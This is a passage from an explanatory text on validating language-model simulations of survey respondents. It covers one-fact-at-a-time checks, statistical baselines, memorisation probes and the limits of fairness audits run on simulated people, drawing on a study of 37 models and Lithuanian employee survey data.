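Each group also needs its own correction. If 5 of the 50 people have a fluctuating illness, an estimate for claimants with such illnesses based on those five alone has a standard error of about 22 points. If the simulation were 40 points too low for this group, applying the overall correction of 20 points would still leave the estimate 20 points too low. A group whose answers the model predicts poorly therefore needs about as many real people as it would without a simulation.

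The method can correct a rating of how serious a six-week suspension would be, but it can't add the suspension to a list that omits it. The interviews might add it if they include an open question.

### Changing one fact at a time

After any repair, a team needs to check whether the simulation has improved for the people concerned. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) demonstrates several checks on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, which had 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 models profiles of 100 of the employees, each containing 11 facts such as age, role and sector, and had the models fill in the questionnaire.

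One check is to change a single fact in the profile and run the model again. Any consistent change in the answers must come from that fact. The researchers compared the size of the change with the difference between the real groups, measuring both in standard deviations of real people's scores.

| Fact changed | Average change in simulated answers | Average difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
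| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | None detected |

These averages are encouraging, since other studies found that models greatly exaggerated or shrank group differences. But some individual measures had large errors. For one kind of work performance, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers shifted by 1.38 standard deviations when the role changed, while the real difference was 0.64.

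The comparison is also limited by the human data. Only 15 of the real employees had just a secondary education. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say that the data don't support the models' gender effect, but the survey could reliably detect only much larger differences, so an effect of 0.06 might be real. For claimants with a fluctuating illness, there may be no human data to compare with. The check would then show how strongly the model reacts to the label, but not whether that reaction is too strong or too weak.

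The apparent size of an effect also depends on the unit. A common measure divides the average change by how much the change varies from person to person, so a tiny but uniform change looks large. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gender effect was 0.40 by that measure, although its answers moved by only 0.10 of a real standard deviation.

### Simple baselines and memory tests

Another check compares the simulation with a statistical method that doesn't use a language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a Gaussian copula, which generates artificial answers with roughly the same frequencies and correlations as real ones. They fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees whom the models were not simulating. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the copula scored 0.82 and the best model 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

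Differences between demographic groups make up only a tenth of that score, but they matter most for anticipating harm to minorities. On that part, the best model beat the copula by 0.52 to 0.38. But a copula given the same 11 facts as the models reached 0.77 on people it had not been fitted to. The comparison somewhat favours the copula, because it simulated all 263 employees and learned from real answers to the same questions. Still, the profiles contained information about group differences that the models failed to use.

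Simpler fixes didn't make the models' answers match real people's either. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried telling the models to avoid bias and showing them examples of real employees' answers. Averaging all 37 models' answers produced a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's. The average smoothed away differences between people but probably kept the errors that the models share.

A team could compare the harms listed by simulated stakeholders with those from a single prompt that mentions no persona, or with an existing checklist. If the personas add no harms that affected people recognise, they aren't worth the extra work.

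A memorisation probe tests whether a model is repeating text from its training data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked each model to reproduce particular survey questions, either from their number alone or after showing it the previous question. No model came close to the published Lithuanian wording on more than 4.7% of attempts, and 22 of the 37 never did. Models that reproduced more of the wording didn't score higher.

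This rules out word-for-word copying as the explanation for the scores, but not more general knowledge. A model could have learned from other research that managers tend to feel more engaged, without having memorised any of the questions. A probe for a test on past incidents should therefore cover the outcome as well as the wording. A team could describe the system without its name, ask what happened when an organisation used it, and exclude the case if the model answers correctly.

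### Fairness audits on simulated people

Some developers may want to use simulated people to test whether a system treats groups equally. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that such an audit could certify a biased system as fair, because the simulated data has its own demographic effects. They didn't run an audit, so this is an inference from their survey results. But it is consistent with the shopping experiments by Seshadri and colleagues, in which the simulated customers could not reveal that the agent failed Black speakers of AAVE more often.

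In an invented example, the agency's system wrongly flags 4% of claimants in stable health and 12% of those with fluctuating illnesses, because the forms and medical letters of the second group often disagree. Before release, the agency tests the system on simulated claims. The model writes a consistent form and letter for every claimant, so the system wrongly flags 4% of both groups and passes the test. The test could also overstate the harm if the model wrote stranger forms for ill claimants than they would write themselves.

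Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend changing one demographic fact at a time to measure the simulation's own effects before relying on an audit. That would help with the strange forms if the agency compared them with real ones. It could make the tidy forms look even safer, because changing "stable health" to "fluctuating illness" would not change the result, and a fair system would also give the same result for both. To find the fault, the agency would have to run the system on forms and letters from real claimants who are ill.
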